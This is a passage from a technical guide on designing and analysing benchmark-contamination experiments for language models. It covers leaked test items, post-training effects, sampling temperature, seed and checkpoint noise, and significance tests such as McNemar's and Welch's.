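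They gave 25 billion tokens of extended pre-training to each of four public base models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. About 15 billion tokens were web text, 6.5 billion were mathematics and 3.6 billion were code. In preliminary runs, training on web text alone had made the models much worse at mathematics and code. In the contaminated arm, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test sets of MBPP and GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, inserted at random positions. The remaining 23 billion tokens contained no injected test items, and neither did the control arm's data.

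Both arms then went through two kinds of post-training, in separate experiments with about the same number of updates. Supervised fine-tuning used worked solutions from the benchmarks' training splits. Reinforcement learning used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which generated 16 answers to each problem and reinforced those with above-average rewards. A program could receive up to 2 points for passing tests and up to half a point for type annotations and brevity. Neither kind of post-training used any of the benchmarks' test problems.

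In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the contaminated model's scores jumped during the exposure, with a much higher peak on MBPP than on GSM8K, then fell back to the control's level as fresh data diluted the leaked data. By the end of pre-training, the gap between the contaminated and control scores was close to zero across the models. After post-training, it returned to roughly 2 to 4 points. Supervised fine-tuning produced a larger gap than reinforcement learning in every model except Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose gap on GSM8K stayed below 2 points after supervised fine-tuning but reached 4 after reinforcement learning.

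A team that scored only the finished base models would therefore have concluded that the leak was harmless. The evidence is weaker for code than for mathematics, because Kocyigit and Yildirim found the smaller models' code scores too noisy and show MBPP gaps only for the larger models. They also trained each arm only once, and the error bars are wide. Both kinds of post-training started from the same pair of checkpoints, so a chance difference between them could have affected both results.

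Post-training can also reduce the effect of a leak. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their MATH models on the benchmark's training set and measured the loss on its test set. The loss fell in models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set, did not change at 10 copies, and rose at higher doses. On problems with altered numbers, which the models had never seen, the loss fell in 14 of 17 conditions. The models seem to have learned some mathematics while forgetting the test solutions. The control's loss on the test set fell as well, so at high doses the difference between the contaminated models and the control shrank.

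The two results are compatible, since five copies is a low dose, but one concerns accuracy in models of up to 4 billion parameters and the other loss in models of at most 344 million. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* also found that fine-tuning hid a code leak in GPT-2, so post-training may not always bring a leak back.

A contamination detector cannot replace a control arm at this stage. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) put test items into the fine-tuning data, which raised pass@1 by an average of 8.8 points more than clean fine-tuning did. After the models were further trained with GRPO, every detection method was less accurate on every benchmark.

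A team should score both models just after the exposure, at the end of pre-training, and after each kind of post-training. It should decide in advance which score is the main result. If the claim is about models that people use, the main result should be a score after post-training.

### Subtracting the gap on an unleaked benchmark

A gap of 3 points on MBPP could include some real learning. To estimate how much, Kocyigit and Yildirim also scored both arms on a second benchmark that tests the same skill and that they had not leaked. For MBPP they used HumanEval, rewritten in MBPP's format. For GSM8K they used GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems. Let M₁ be the score on the leaked benchmark and M₂ the score on the unleaked one. The difference between the two gaps is

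d = [M₁(contaminated) − M₁(control)] − [M₂(contaminated) − M₂(control)].

The second bracket estimates the learning that carries over to other problems, and d estimates the overestimation. The scores in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Stage | Benchmark | Contaminated arm | Control arm | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | MBPP | 43.0 | 40.0 | 3.0 | |
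| | HumanEval | 30.5 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | MBPP | 44.0 | 41.5 | 2.5 | |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 31.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The MBPP gaps after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning are nearly the same. The whole gap is overestimation after supervised fine-tuning, but most of it carries over to HumanEval after reinforcement learning. However, the 1.8 points on HumanEval are only three problems, so chance could easily produce this difference.

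The formula assumes that the same improvement in skill raises both benchmark scores by the same number of points. If learning from the leak raises the MBPP score by 3 points but the HumanEval score by only 1, because HumanEval is harder for this model, then d is 2 even though the model memorized nothing. Kocyigit and Yildirim acknowledge that HumanEval and MBPP are not directly comparable in difficulty, and they calculate d only for mathematics. GSMPlus is closer to GSM8K in difficulty, but it consists of altered problems, so the formula may count gains from remembering the original problems as learning.

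The published results follow the same pattern as the invented ones. Supervised fine-tuning widened the gap on the leaked benchmarks but not on the unleaked ones, while reinforcement learning widened it on both. On mathematics, d grew with model size after supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, it shrank with size and became negative, meaning that the contaminated model gained more on the unleaked benchmark than on the leaked one. There is no obvious way a leak could cause this, so at least part of the trend is probably noise.

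### Learning or familiarity with the prompt

Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that reinforcement learning may have drawn more general skills out of the leaked problems. *Echo Chamber* (2025) provides some independent support for this kind of transfer. It followed models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from pre-training onward and found that reinforcement learning on GSM8K also improved scores on the harder MATH benchmark. But transfer alone can't explain the gap, because both arms had the same reinforcement learning, so the contaminated arm must have started with some advantage.

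That advantage may have come from the prompt format. Kocyigit and Yildirim injected the test items in the exact wording of the evaluation prompt and gave HumanEval the same format as MBPP, so the contaminated arm had been trained on the format of both code benchmarks. They suspect that this and the high quality of the injected text contributed to the gains. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes this sort of training, which uses knowledge of the test's tasks, from training on leaked test data.

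Familiarity with the prompt would also explain why the two kinds of post-training had different effects. On mathematics, supervised fine-tuning used the evaluation prompt, so the control arm could also learn the format. Reinforcement learning used a different prompt, with a worked example and tags around the reasoning and the answer, so the control arm got no practice in the evaluation format.

Familiarity with a task can have a very large effect on scores. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then familiarized every model with the task by reinforcement learning, first on one labeled example and then on the test questions without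 their answers. In the second stage, they rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. The average lead almost disappeared, although models trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. Accuracy was nearly as high on questions left out of this training, which suggests that the gains did not come mainly from overfitting to the test questions.

At the end of pre-training, the contaminated models had almost no lead on either the leaked or the unleaked benchmarks, which fits this explanation less well. For the explanation to hold, any benefit from knowing the prompt must have faded by then and returned during reinforcement learning. This is possible, since *Echo Chamber* also found that reinforcement learning amplifies one style of answer from the pre-training data and suppresses the others. But general skills learned from the leak could have faded and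 returned in the same way.

Scoring both arms on HumanEval with an unfamiliar prompt would help show why the contaminated arm leads. If the lead disappeared, it probably came from familiarity with the original prompt, and if it remained, the injected problems probably taught some programming. A placebo arm would then show whether they taught any more than 500 other exercises would have. Familiarity with the prompt raises both gaps, so for now the wider gap on HumanEval is weak evidence of learning, and d may be too low because the subtraction removes the effect of familiarity as if it were skill.

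### Temperature and solution length

A model assigns a score to every possible next token. The decoding software divides these scores by a number called the temperature, then turns them into probabilities and picks a token. At temperatures close to 0 it nearly always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their MATH models at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Scores were stable up to about 0.56 and then fell quickly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by about half for models trained on up to 10 copies of the test set. With 1,000 copies, the score fell by a factor of about 40, to the level of the uncontaminated models. The same contamination could therefore appear to have a very large effect or almost none, depending on the sampling temperature.

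Long solutions are harder to reproduce from memory, because the model has to get every token right. If each token has a 99% chance of being correct, the model reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. In the largest MATH model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

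The chance of error isn't constant within a solution, however. Most of the models became more certain as they went along, and Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss at token *t* as E + A · t^(−α). The chance of reproducing all *T* tokens is then approximately

P(T) = exp[−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)].

If E is clearly above zero, this chance falls exponentially with length. If E is near zero, it depends on α, which describes how fast the loss falls within a solution. With E = 0 and A = 0.5, the chance of reproducing 100 tokens is about 0.01% when α is 0.5 and 41% when α is 1.5. With α at 1.5, it never falls below 37%, however long the solution is. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that sampling at temperature τ changes α to roughly α/τ. By this estimate, a model with an α of 0.8 at temperature 1 would have an α of 1.6 at temperature 0.5, which is high enough for it to reproduce long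 solutions.

They call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum" that separates memorization from real ability. Their experiment shows that memorized answers disappear at high temperatures, but it doesn't show that real ability survives, because the uncontaminated models could solve almost no MATH problems at any temperature. A drop in one model's score as the temperature rises is therefore poor evidence of contamination unless a control model's score drops less.

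On code, temperature may have a smaller effect because most HumanEval and MBPP solutions are short, but the effect may not be negligible. The best temperature also depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues found that a model with 679 million parameters did best at 0.2 on pass@1 and at 0.8 on pass@100, where more varied attempts help. If a team reports each measure at its best temperature, both the measure and the temperature change, and either could explain a smaller gap on pass@100.

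The team should therefore write down the decoding settings before it scores either arm. It can choose them by testing a clean model on problems outside the benchmark, such as MBPP's training split, and should then use them for both arms. Trying several temperatures and reporting the largest gap would tend to produce a positive result even if the leak had no effect, because scores vary by chance. It would be sensible to use a low temperature such as 0.2 as the main setting, where memorization has its full effect, and to report scores at 1.0 as well, whatever they show.

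The plan should also fix the prompt, the number of samples, the maximum output length and the rules for when an answer ends. Chen and colleagues, for example, stopped generation when the model began a new function or class. Without such a rule, a contaminated model might continue into the next problem, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did, and an error in the extra code could make a correct answer fail.

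## Estimating how much scores differ between runs by chance

A team can't tell whether the leak contributed to a 3-point score gap between contaminated and clean models until it knows how much scores differ between clean runs of the same recipe.

### Five sources of variation

A benchmark score varies by chance with the choice of problems, the random sampling of programs from the model, the starting weights, the order of the training data, and the checkpoint at which training stops. Let N be the number of problems, K the number of programs generated per problem, pᵢ the probability that the model solves problem i in one attempt, and p̄ the average of pᵢ over the N problems.

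| Source | Standard deviation of the score | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problems | √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²] / N | One model's results on each problem |
| Random decoding | √[Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K] / N | Several programs per problem from one model |
| Starting weights | √[Σ(sₘ − s̄)² / (M − 1)] | Scores s₁ to s_M of M models that differ only in starting weights |
| Data order | √[Σ(sₘ − s̄)² / (M − 1)] | Scores of M models that differ only in data order |
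| Final checkpoint | √[Σ(uₜ − ū)² / (n − 1)] | Scores uₜ of the last n checkpoints of one run |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first two quantities data noise and prediction noise. The other three follow *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), which also averages each run's score over its last checkpoints before comparing runs. Averaging removes some of the checkpoint noise, so a team that plans to report only the final checkpoint should skip it.

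Suppose a model solves half of HumanEval's 164 problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If it samples one program per problem, the standard deviation of its score is 2.3 points from decoding and 3.1 points from the choice of problems. Variances add, so the total standard deviation is 3.9 points. Sampling 200 programs per problem reduces the decoding part to 0.2 points but leaves the part from the choice of problems at 3.1.

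Each kind of repetition captures only some of the variation.

| What the team repeats | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling more programs from one model | Decoding | Problems and everything in training |
| Redrawing the problems at random for one model | Problems, and any remaining decoding noise | Everything in training |
| Scoring the last checkpoints of one run | Checkpoint, and any remaining decoding noise | Problems, starting weights, most of data order |
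| Retraining with new starting weights | Starting weights, checkpoint, and any remaining decoding noise | Problems, data order |
| Retraining with new starting weights and data order | Everything except the choice of problems | Problems |

Sampling one model five times therefore doesn't show how much its score would change if the team retrained it. Suppose retraining shifts a score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and decoding adds 2.3 points when the team samples one program per problem. With K programs per problem, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of √[2(1.5² + 2.3²/K)], which is 3.9 points for K = 1, 2.2 for K = 20 and 2.1 for K = 200. To get below 2.1 points, the team has to train more models.

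Decoding noise can be large enough to hide an effect. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on small mathematics benchmarks, changing only the evaluation seed, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in pass@1. The upper figure is for AIME'24, which has 30 questions. If a model's answers to different questions are independent, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, so the 15 may be the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Even so, a single evaluation on so few questions is very unreliable.

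### Seed spreads on HumanEval and MBPP

Few teams have published how much code benchmark scores vary between seeds. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) did so for HumanEval in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, in the same order, and varied only the seed for the starting weights. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ten final scores on five of their benchmarks.

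| Benchmark | Number of problems | Mean score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.89 | 1.75 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.10 | 0.52 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.80 | 2.04 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 14,042 | 25.86 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 10,042 | 70.08 | 0.12 |

A standard deviation of 1.75 points is about three problems on HumanEval. The gap between two clean models then has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and if scores are roughly normally distributed, about one pair in twenty would differ by more than 4.8 points. Kocyigit and Yildirim ran each arm once and found gaps of 2 to 4 points after post-training, which are below that threshold. The comparison is loose because both arms started from the same public checkpoint and the gaps were on other benchmarks.

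The estimate of 1.75 points is uncertain because it comes from only ten runs, and the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 1.2 to 3.2 points. Averaged over 21 checkpoints during training, the spread between seeds was only 1.11 points. All ten models read their data in the same order, so runs that also changed the order would probably vary more.

For MBPP, Heineman and colleagues measured how much scores vary between checkpoints of the same run, rather than between runs. They scored the last 30 checkpoints of four OLMo 2 models, spaced 1,000 training steps apart, and divided the standard deviation by the mean score.

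| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| MBPP | 25.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 4.7% |

These are percentages of the score, so 7.5% means about 2.3 points for a 7-billion-parameter model that solves 30% of MBPP. Heineman and colleagues also compared at least eight open models trained with similar amounts of computing. The best and worst differed on MBPP by 22% of their average score, which is less than one standard deviation of the smallest model's checkpoint noise. An academic group that can afford only models of that size may find that MBPP barely separates good models from bad ones, let alone a contaminated model from its control.

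### Can the last checkpoints stand in for new seeds?

Scoring extra checkpoints takes far less compute than training extra models. To test whether the noise among one run's checkpoints can be used to estimate the noise between runs, Heineman and colleagues spent 23,000 GPU-hours training 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the noise among a run's last checkpoints correlated strongly with the noise from starting weights (R² of 0.82) and from data order (0.86). They concluded that checkpoint noise is a reasonable estimate of the noise in training.

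The correlation shows that benchmarks whose scores vary more between checkpoints also tend to vary more between seeds, but not that the two kinds of noise are equally large. If seed noise were always three times checkpoint noise, the correlation would be perfect, but a team that used checkpoint noise to estimate seed noise would underestimate it by a factor of three.

There is also a reason to expect an underestimate. The checkpoints at the end of a run share their starting weights and nearly all of their training data. Write the score of run m at checkpoint t as

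score = μ + aₘ + bₘₜ,

where μ is the recipe's average score, aₘ is luck that persists through the end of the run, and bₘₜ is fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The last checkpoints of one run reveal only b. If a has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and b one of 1.0, new runs will vary by 1.8 points while the checkpoints vary by 1.0. Averaging the last checkpoints reduces b but leaves a untouched.

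A handful of checkpoints isn't enough even to estimate b well. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of the last 30 checkpoints and compared their standard deviations with that of the full set. With five checkpoints, the two were within 20% of each other 52% of the time on HumanEval and 43% on MBPP. With twenty, they were that close at least 96% of the time on both benchmarks, but a subset containing two-thirds of the full set would be expected to have a similar standard deviation.

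Checkpoint noise is useful for choosing a benchmark before training anything, but it is probably too low to use as the noise floor for a contamination gap.

### Spreads in other recent pre-training experiments

Other experiments have repeated different parts of training, so their spreads are not interchangeable. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) repeated whole runs to compare two ways of cleaning web text, training a 400-million-parameter model on each corpus with five seeds. They measured the Core score, an average over 22 tasks on which 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The two corpora averaged 15.39 and 14.16, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.36. The lowest score on the better corpus (14.83) was above the highest on the other (14.55), so the 1.2-point difference is convincing.

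The same measurements make some of the paper's other comparisons look weaker. At this size, the strongest competing method in the main results trailed by 0.69 points, but each method was run only once. If that method's runs vary about as much, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.53 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.69. Yu and colleagues did not repeat runs at their larger sizes.

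*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) repeated only the last 10% of a run, finishing the training of a 1.6-billion-parameter model three times on separate sets of data. The three resulting models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten tasks, a standard deviation of 0.1. Individual tasks varied by up to 0.9 points. Most of the apparent stability comes from averaging. If the ten tasks varied independently by the amounts reported, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.16. A contamination experiment on one or two code benchmarks would gain little stability from averaging.

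All three continuations shared their starting weights and the first 90% of their data, so the spread in their scores underestimates the spread among models trained from scratch. The design is close to right for matched extended pre-training, where both arms also start from the same checkpoint.

*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models that started from the same random weights, one of which had a short warm-up on artificial sequences before ordinary pre-training. It scored both models every 1,000 steps and reported the average difference over the second half of training and the standard deviation of that difference across checkpoints. For models with 3 billion parameters trained on one of the paper's data mixtures, the warm-up raised the HellaSwag score by 3.5 points with a standard deviation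 of 0.2, and the COPA score by 2.3 points with a standard deviation of 2.4.

Those standard deviations measure how much the difference varied within one pair of runs, not how much it would vary with a new pair. Yamaguchi and colleagues used three seeds for only one comparison, at 3 billion parameters on another mixture. Relying on one checkpoint is also risky. On a grammar benchmark, the difference at the final checkpoint had the opposite sign from the average over checkpoints in 6 of 12 comparisons, although the sign never changed on the average of their ten other tasks.

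The largest seed effect comes from fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) revised the data used to teach a model to reason in Greek, and built five more corpora when accuracy failed to rise. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The model always chose the most probable next token, so decoding did not cause the differences. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

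Fine-tuning on Greek may be less stable than pre-training on code, but the result still shows that two runs can be too few to estimate the noise. Two of the runs agreed closely and the third collapsed. A team that had done only the first two would have estimated the noise at 0.2 points.

### Is the spread between seeds the right yardstick?

Wang argues against judging differences by the spread between training seeds. Every model is tested on the same problems, so that spread leaves out the chance variation from which problems the benchmark contains. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, and each gives the same answers every time. Repeating the test would show no variation, yet another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Some seeds can also make training fail, and then two runs of the same recipe differ by far more than the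 choice of problems would explain. Among pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, Wang found more significant differences than expected on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and fewer than expected on HellaSwag.

This argument works for a claim about two finished models, but a contamination experiment tests the effect of a training intervention. Δ compares two training recipes, and each trained model is only one sample of what its recipe can produce. A calculation that varies only the problems treats the two models as fixed, so it can show that they differ but not that the leak caused the difference.

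Wang's result on Natural Questions supports this reply, because a test based on the problems alone would have flagged too many models as different when they differed only in the seed. If one model in such a pair had also seen leaked answers, the team would have mistaken a difference caused by the seed for an effect of the leak. Madaan and colleagues likewise regard the seed spread as closer to what a comparison of two data mixtures requires. The seed spread was usually well below the uncertainty from the choice of problems, which on HumanEval gave a single model an average 95% interval of about 4 points either way.

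Failed runs are part of the variation, but a team may reasonably want to exclude them from its estimate. It can define failure in advance, for example by the loss on ordinary text, and replace failed runs in both arms.

Whether to also count variation from the choice of problems depends on the claim. To estimate how much a leak inflates the HumanEval score, its 164 problems can be treated as fixed, an exception Wang allows when only a specific set of questions matters. Generalizing to other code benchmarks requires including the variation between problems. Comparing the models problem by problem keeps its contribution small, because similar models tend to fail the same problems. For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, Wang puts the standard error of the difference at about 6 points if they attempt different problems once each, and at 1 to 2 points if they attempt the same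 problems many times.

The noise from decoding is easy to estimate because the program for each problem is sampled independently. In a simulation with 100 questions and five attempts at each, Wang's estimate from the individual answers had about 500 times less variance than an estimate from the five total scores. Wang acknowledges that this method fails for training seeds, which shift the answers to many problems together. Measuring their effect requires training several models.

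### Setting a noise floor before the experiment

The noise floor is the distribution of score differences between runs with no injected contamination. The team should measure it before scoring a contaminated model, so that the model's score can't influence the choice of threshold.

1. Train several clean models with the planned recipe, changing every random choice that will differ between the arms.
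2. Take them through the same post-training as the real arms and score them with the same prompts, temperature and number of programs.
3. Compute the gap between every two models and record the standard deviation of the scores, the typical gap and the largest gap.
4. Do this for each result the team plans to report.

Suppose five clean models score 11.0%, 12.2%, 12.8%, 13.4% and 15.2% on HumanEval. These invented scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The ten pairs of models differ by 1.9 points on average, four pairs differ by more than 2 points, and the largest difference is 4.2. With this much variation, a 2-point gap between one contaminated run and one clean run could easily be due to chance. The ten differences come from only five models, so they are not ten independent measurements.

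A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five runs, and from 0.5 to 6.3 times with three. Three clean runs can therefore be enough to show that a benchmark is too noisy to be useful, but not that its noise is low.

Matched runs need a different noise estimate because the two arms share a seed and data order, so their scores may rise and fall together. If each arm's score has standard deviation σ and the correlation between them is ρ, the gap has a standard deviation of σ√[2(1 − ρ)]. With σ at 1.75 points, that is 2.5 points for ρ = 0 and 0.8 for ρ = 0.9. Comparing clean models trained with different seeds would therefore overestimate the noise if the matched scores are strongly correlated. Two clean runs with the same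 seed can't be used to estimate it either, because they would be identical on deterministic software.

A better comparison uses pairs of clean models trained with the same seed. One model trains on the clean corpus. The other trains on the same corpus, except that the documents test items would have replaced are swapped for other ordinary documents of the same length. Any score gap within a pair therefore comes from a change of the same size as the injection, but with no test items added. Repeating this with several seeds gives the noise floor for matched runs directly, without estimating ρ.

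Results calculated from several scores need their own estimate of chance variation. The difference between the gaps on a leaked and an unleaked benchmark combines four scores. If each gap has a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the gaps vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. An experiment can therefore be precise enough to detect a contamination gap but not to estimate how much of it is overestimation.

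Estimating chance variation by training five clean models from scratch would take about 5,700 GPU-hours if each run used as much compute as Hubble's smallest runs. Repeating only the end of training takes much less compute. Gao and colleagues' full run took 1,536 GPU-hours, so each extra continuation took about 150. The clean models also serve as control runs in the main experiment.

The contaminated arm needs repeated runs too, because a leak can change the spread of scores as well as their average. Near a dose at which scores suddenly jump, as they did on MATH, the jump might occur with some seeds and not with others. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation over three runs on SQuAD was about three times as large with leaked answers as in the control arm. Three runs are too few to prove that the leak caused the difference, but a team that assumes equal spreads could set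 its noise floor too low.

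## Testing whether the difference is real

A significance test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the leak had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a gap significant if p is below 0.05. Chance variation can come from the choice of problems, the seed or both, depending on what the team repeated, so the test has to match the design.

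### One run in each arm

Suppose each arm is a single model that writes one program for each of MBPP's 500 test problems, and that the control solves 200 problems and the contaminated model solves 220.

| | Contaminated model passes | Contaminated model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control passes | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Control fails | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 220 | 280 | 500 |

The independent-samples test uses only the two totals. With scores p₁ and p₀ on N problems, the standard error of the gap is

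SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/N + p₀(1 − p₀)/N].

The standard error of the gap is 3.1 points, so the 4-point gap gives z = 4/3.1 ≈ 1.3. The p-value is 0.20, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.1 to 10.1 points.

This calculation treats the models as if they had taken different tests. Since both attempted the same problems, most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. McNemar's test, from 1947, is an item-by-item comparison that uses only the problems on which the models disagree. Let w be the number solved only by the contaminated model and l the number solved only by the control. If neither model is better, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and

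z = (w − l)/√(w + l) = (60 − 40)/√100 = 2.0.

The p-value is now 0.046, and the interval narrows to between 0.1 and 7.9 points.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a version of this test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to check whether compressing a model has made it worse. They calculate that the independent-samples formula overstates the standard error by a factor of 2.2 when two models each solve half the problems and disagree on 10% of them. In one experiment, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.79 points lower than the original across several benchmarks. The item-by-item test gave a p-value of 0.00002 for this drop, which would not have been statistically significant under the independent-samples formula.

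The formula for z is an approximation. The exact probability of at least 60 heads in 100 tosses is 0.028, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact test for fewer than 25 disagreements. For larger numbers, it subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between w and l before computing z. This correction also gives 0.057 in the coin example. Software computes the exact test instantly, so there is little reason to use an approximation.

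Two runs of the same model can disagree on individual items, so disagreements alone are not evidence of a difference. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 twice on the same 18 flawed items. The model rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. The p-value for that comparison is 1, as expected when a model is compared with itself.

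McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail for each problem. If the team samples several programs per problem, it can compute the difference in pass rates on each problem and divide the average difference by its standard error. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, Wang estimates that this lowers the gap needed for significance from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real gap of a given size. If the models disagree on a share f of the problems and the true gap is δ, Kübler and colleagues' formula gives approximately

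power = 1 − Φ(t − δ√(N/f)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and t is 1.96 for a two-sided test. In the MBPP example, f is 20%, so the test would detect a true gap of 4 points only about half the time. For 80% power, the gap has to be 5.6 points on MBPP or 9.8 on HumanEval. Problems that both models solve or both fail add nothing to the power, so Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping those on which the models are unlikely to disagree. A contamination team could drop the problems that every clean pilot model solves, which would save computing. It would then have to multiply the gap by the share of problems it kept to recover the effect on the full benchmark score.

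The results of both tests apply only to these two trained models, so a team can mistake a difference caused by the random seed for an effect of the leak. This mistake is more likely with a more sensitive test. Suppose seeds shift the models' true scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the item-by-item standard error is 2 points, as in the example. The test would then find a significant difference between two clean models with different seeds about 18% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. If averaging over many programs reduced the standard error to 1 point, this false positive rate would rise to 40%.

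### The 2-to-4-point gaps after post-training

*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* uses the independent-samples formula for its error bars. The table gives the half-width of the 95% interval, in percentage points, when both models score about the same.

| Benchmark | Problems | Score of 10% | Score of 30% | Score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| MBPP | 500 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
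| HumanEval | 164 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.8 |

A gap of 2 to 4 points on MBPP could therefore be due to chance unless the models solve only about a tenth of the problems. On GSM8K, only the largest of the gaps might be larger than chance would explain.

These intervals are probably too wide for comparing the particular models in each pair, because both models started from the same checkpoint and attempted the same problems. If their results differed on 10% of the MBPP problems, the half-width of an item-by-item comparison would be 2.8 points, and some of the gaps could be significant. Anyone with the results on each problem could check this without training anything. But as estimates of the leak's effect, the intervals omit variation between training seeds. Kocyigit and Yildirim acknowledge this, and with one run per arm they could not estimate that variation.

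### Several runs in each arm

With several runs per arm, each trained model counts as one observation. Welch's t-test compares the average scores x̄₁ and x̄₀ of n₁ contaminated and n₀ clean runs:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₀)/√(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀),

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the scores within each arm. It doesn't assume that the arms vary equally, which suits an experiment in which the leak may change the spread as well as the average. With few runs, t has to be larger than the usual 1.96 because the standard deviations are themselves uncertain. For two arms of five runs with similar spreads, the threshold is about 2.3. Yu and colleagues applied Welch's test to their five runs on each of two web corpora and found a p-value below 0.001. Their averages and standard deviations give a t of 5.2.

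A team with only one contaminated run can still compare it with several clean ones if it assumes that scores have the same spread in both arms. The five invented clean scores from the noise-floor example average 12.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. A single contaminated run would have to score 4.7 points above that average for the difference to be significant.

If the runs are matched, with one model in each arm for every seed, the team can test the differences directly. Let d̄ be the average difference over n seeds and s_d the standard deviation of the differences. Then

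t = d̄/(s_d/√n).

Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated one comparison with three seeds. Without the warm-up, the models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over the downstream tasks. The warm-up raised those scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, an average gain of 1.8. The 95% interval for that gain is about ±0.3 points when calculated from the three differences, and ±0.5 if we treat the six runs as unrelated.

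With five seeds, matching raises the threshold for t from 2.3 to 2.8, because five differences contain less information about the spread than ten separate scores do. Matching is therefore worthwhile only if the correlation between the arms' scores is above about 0.3. The team should choose the test when it designs the runs, since choosing the smaller of two p-values afterward makes false positives more likely.

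The same formula is more favorable to Kocyigit and Yildirim's mathematics results. After reinforcement learning, the GSM8K gap was between about 2 and 4 points in all four base models. If we treat the four gaps as independent observations of one effect, t is at least 5 wherever they fall in that range, and the p-value is at most about 0.015. Each gap comes from a separate pair of training runs, so this calculation includes some seed variation. The evidence is still weak because the pairs may share a data order and we are picking the most consistent result after seeing it. But it suggests that chance is a less likely explanation than the separate error bars imply. There are too few models to do the same for MBPP.

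Permutation tests do not assume that scores follow a normal distribution. If the leak has no effect, the labels "contaminated" and "control" are arbitrary, and any five of the ten runs could have been labeled "contaminated". The team computes the gap for every possible labeling and counts how many gaps are at least as large as the observed one. The Mann–Whitney test does the same with ranks instead of scores, so one extreme run has less influence.

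For five runs against five, the number of possible labelings is

C(10, 5) = 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252.

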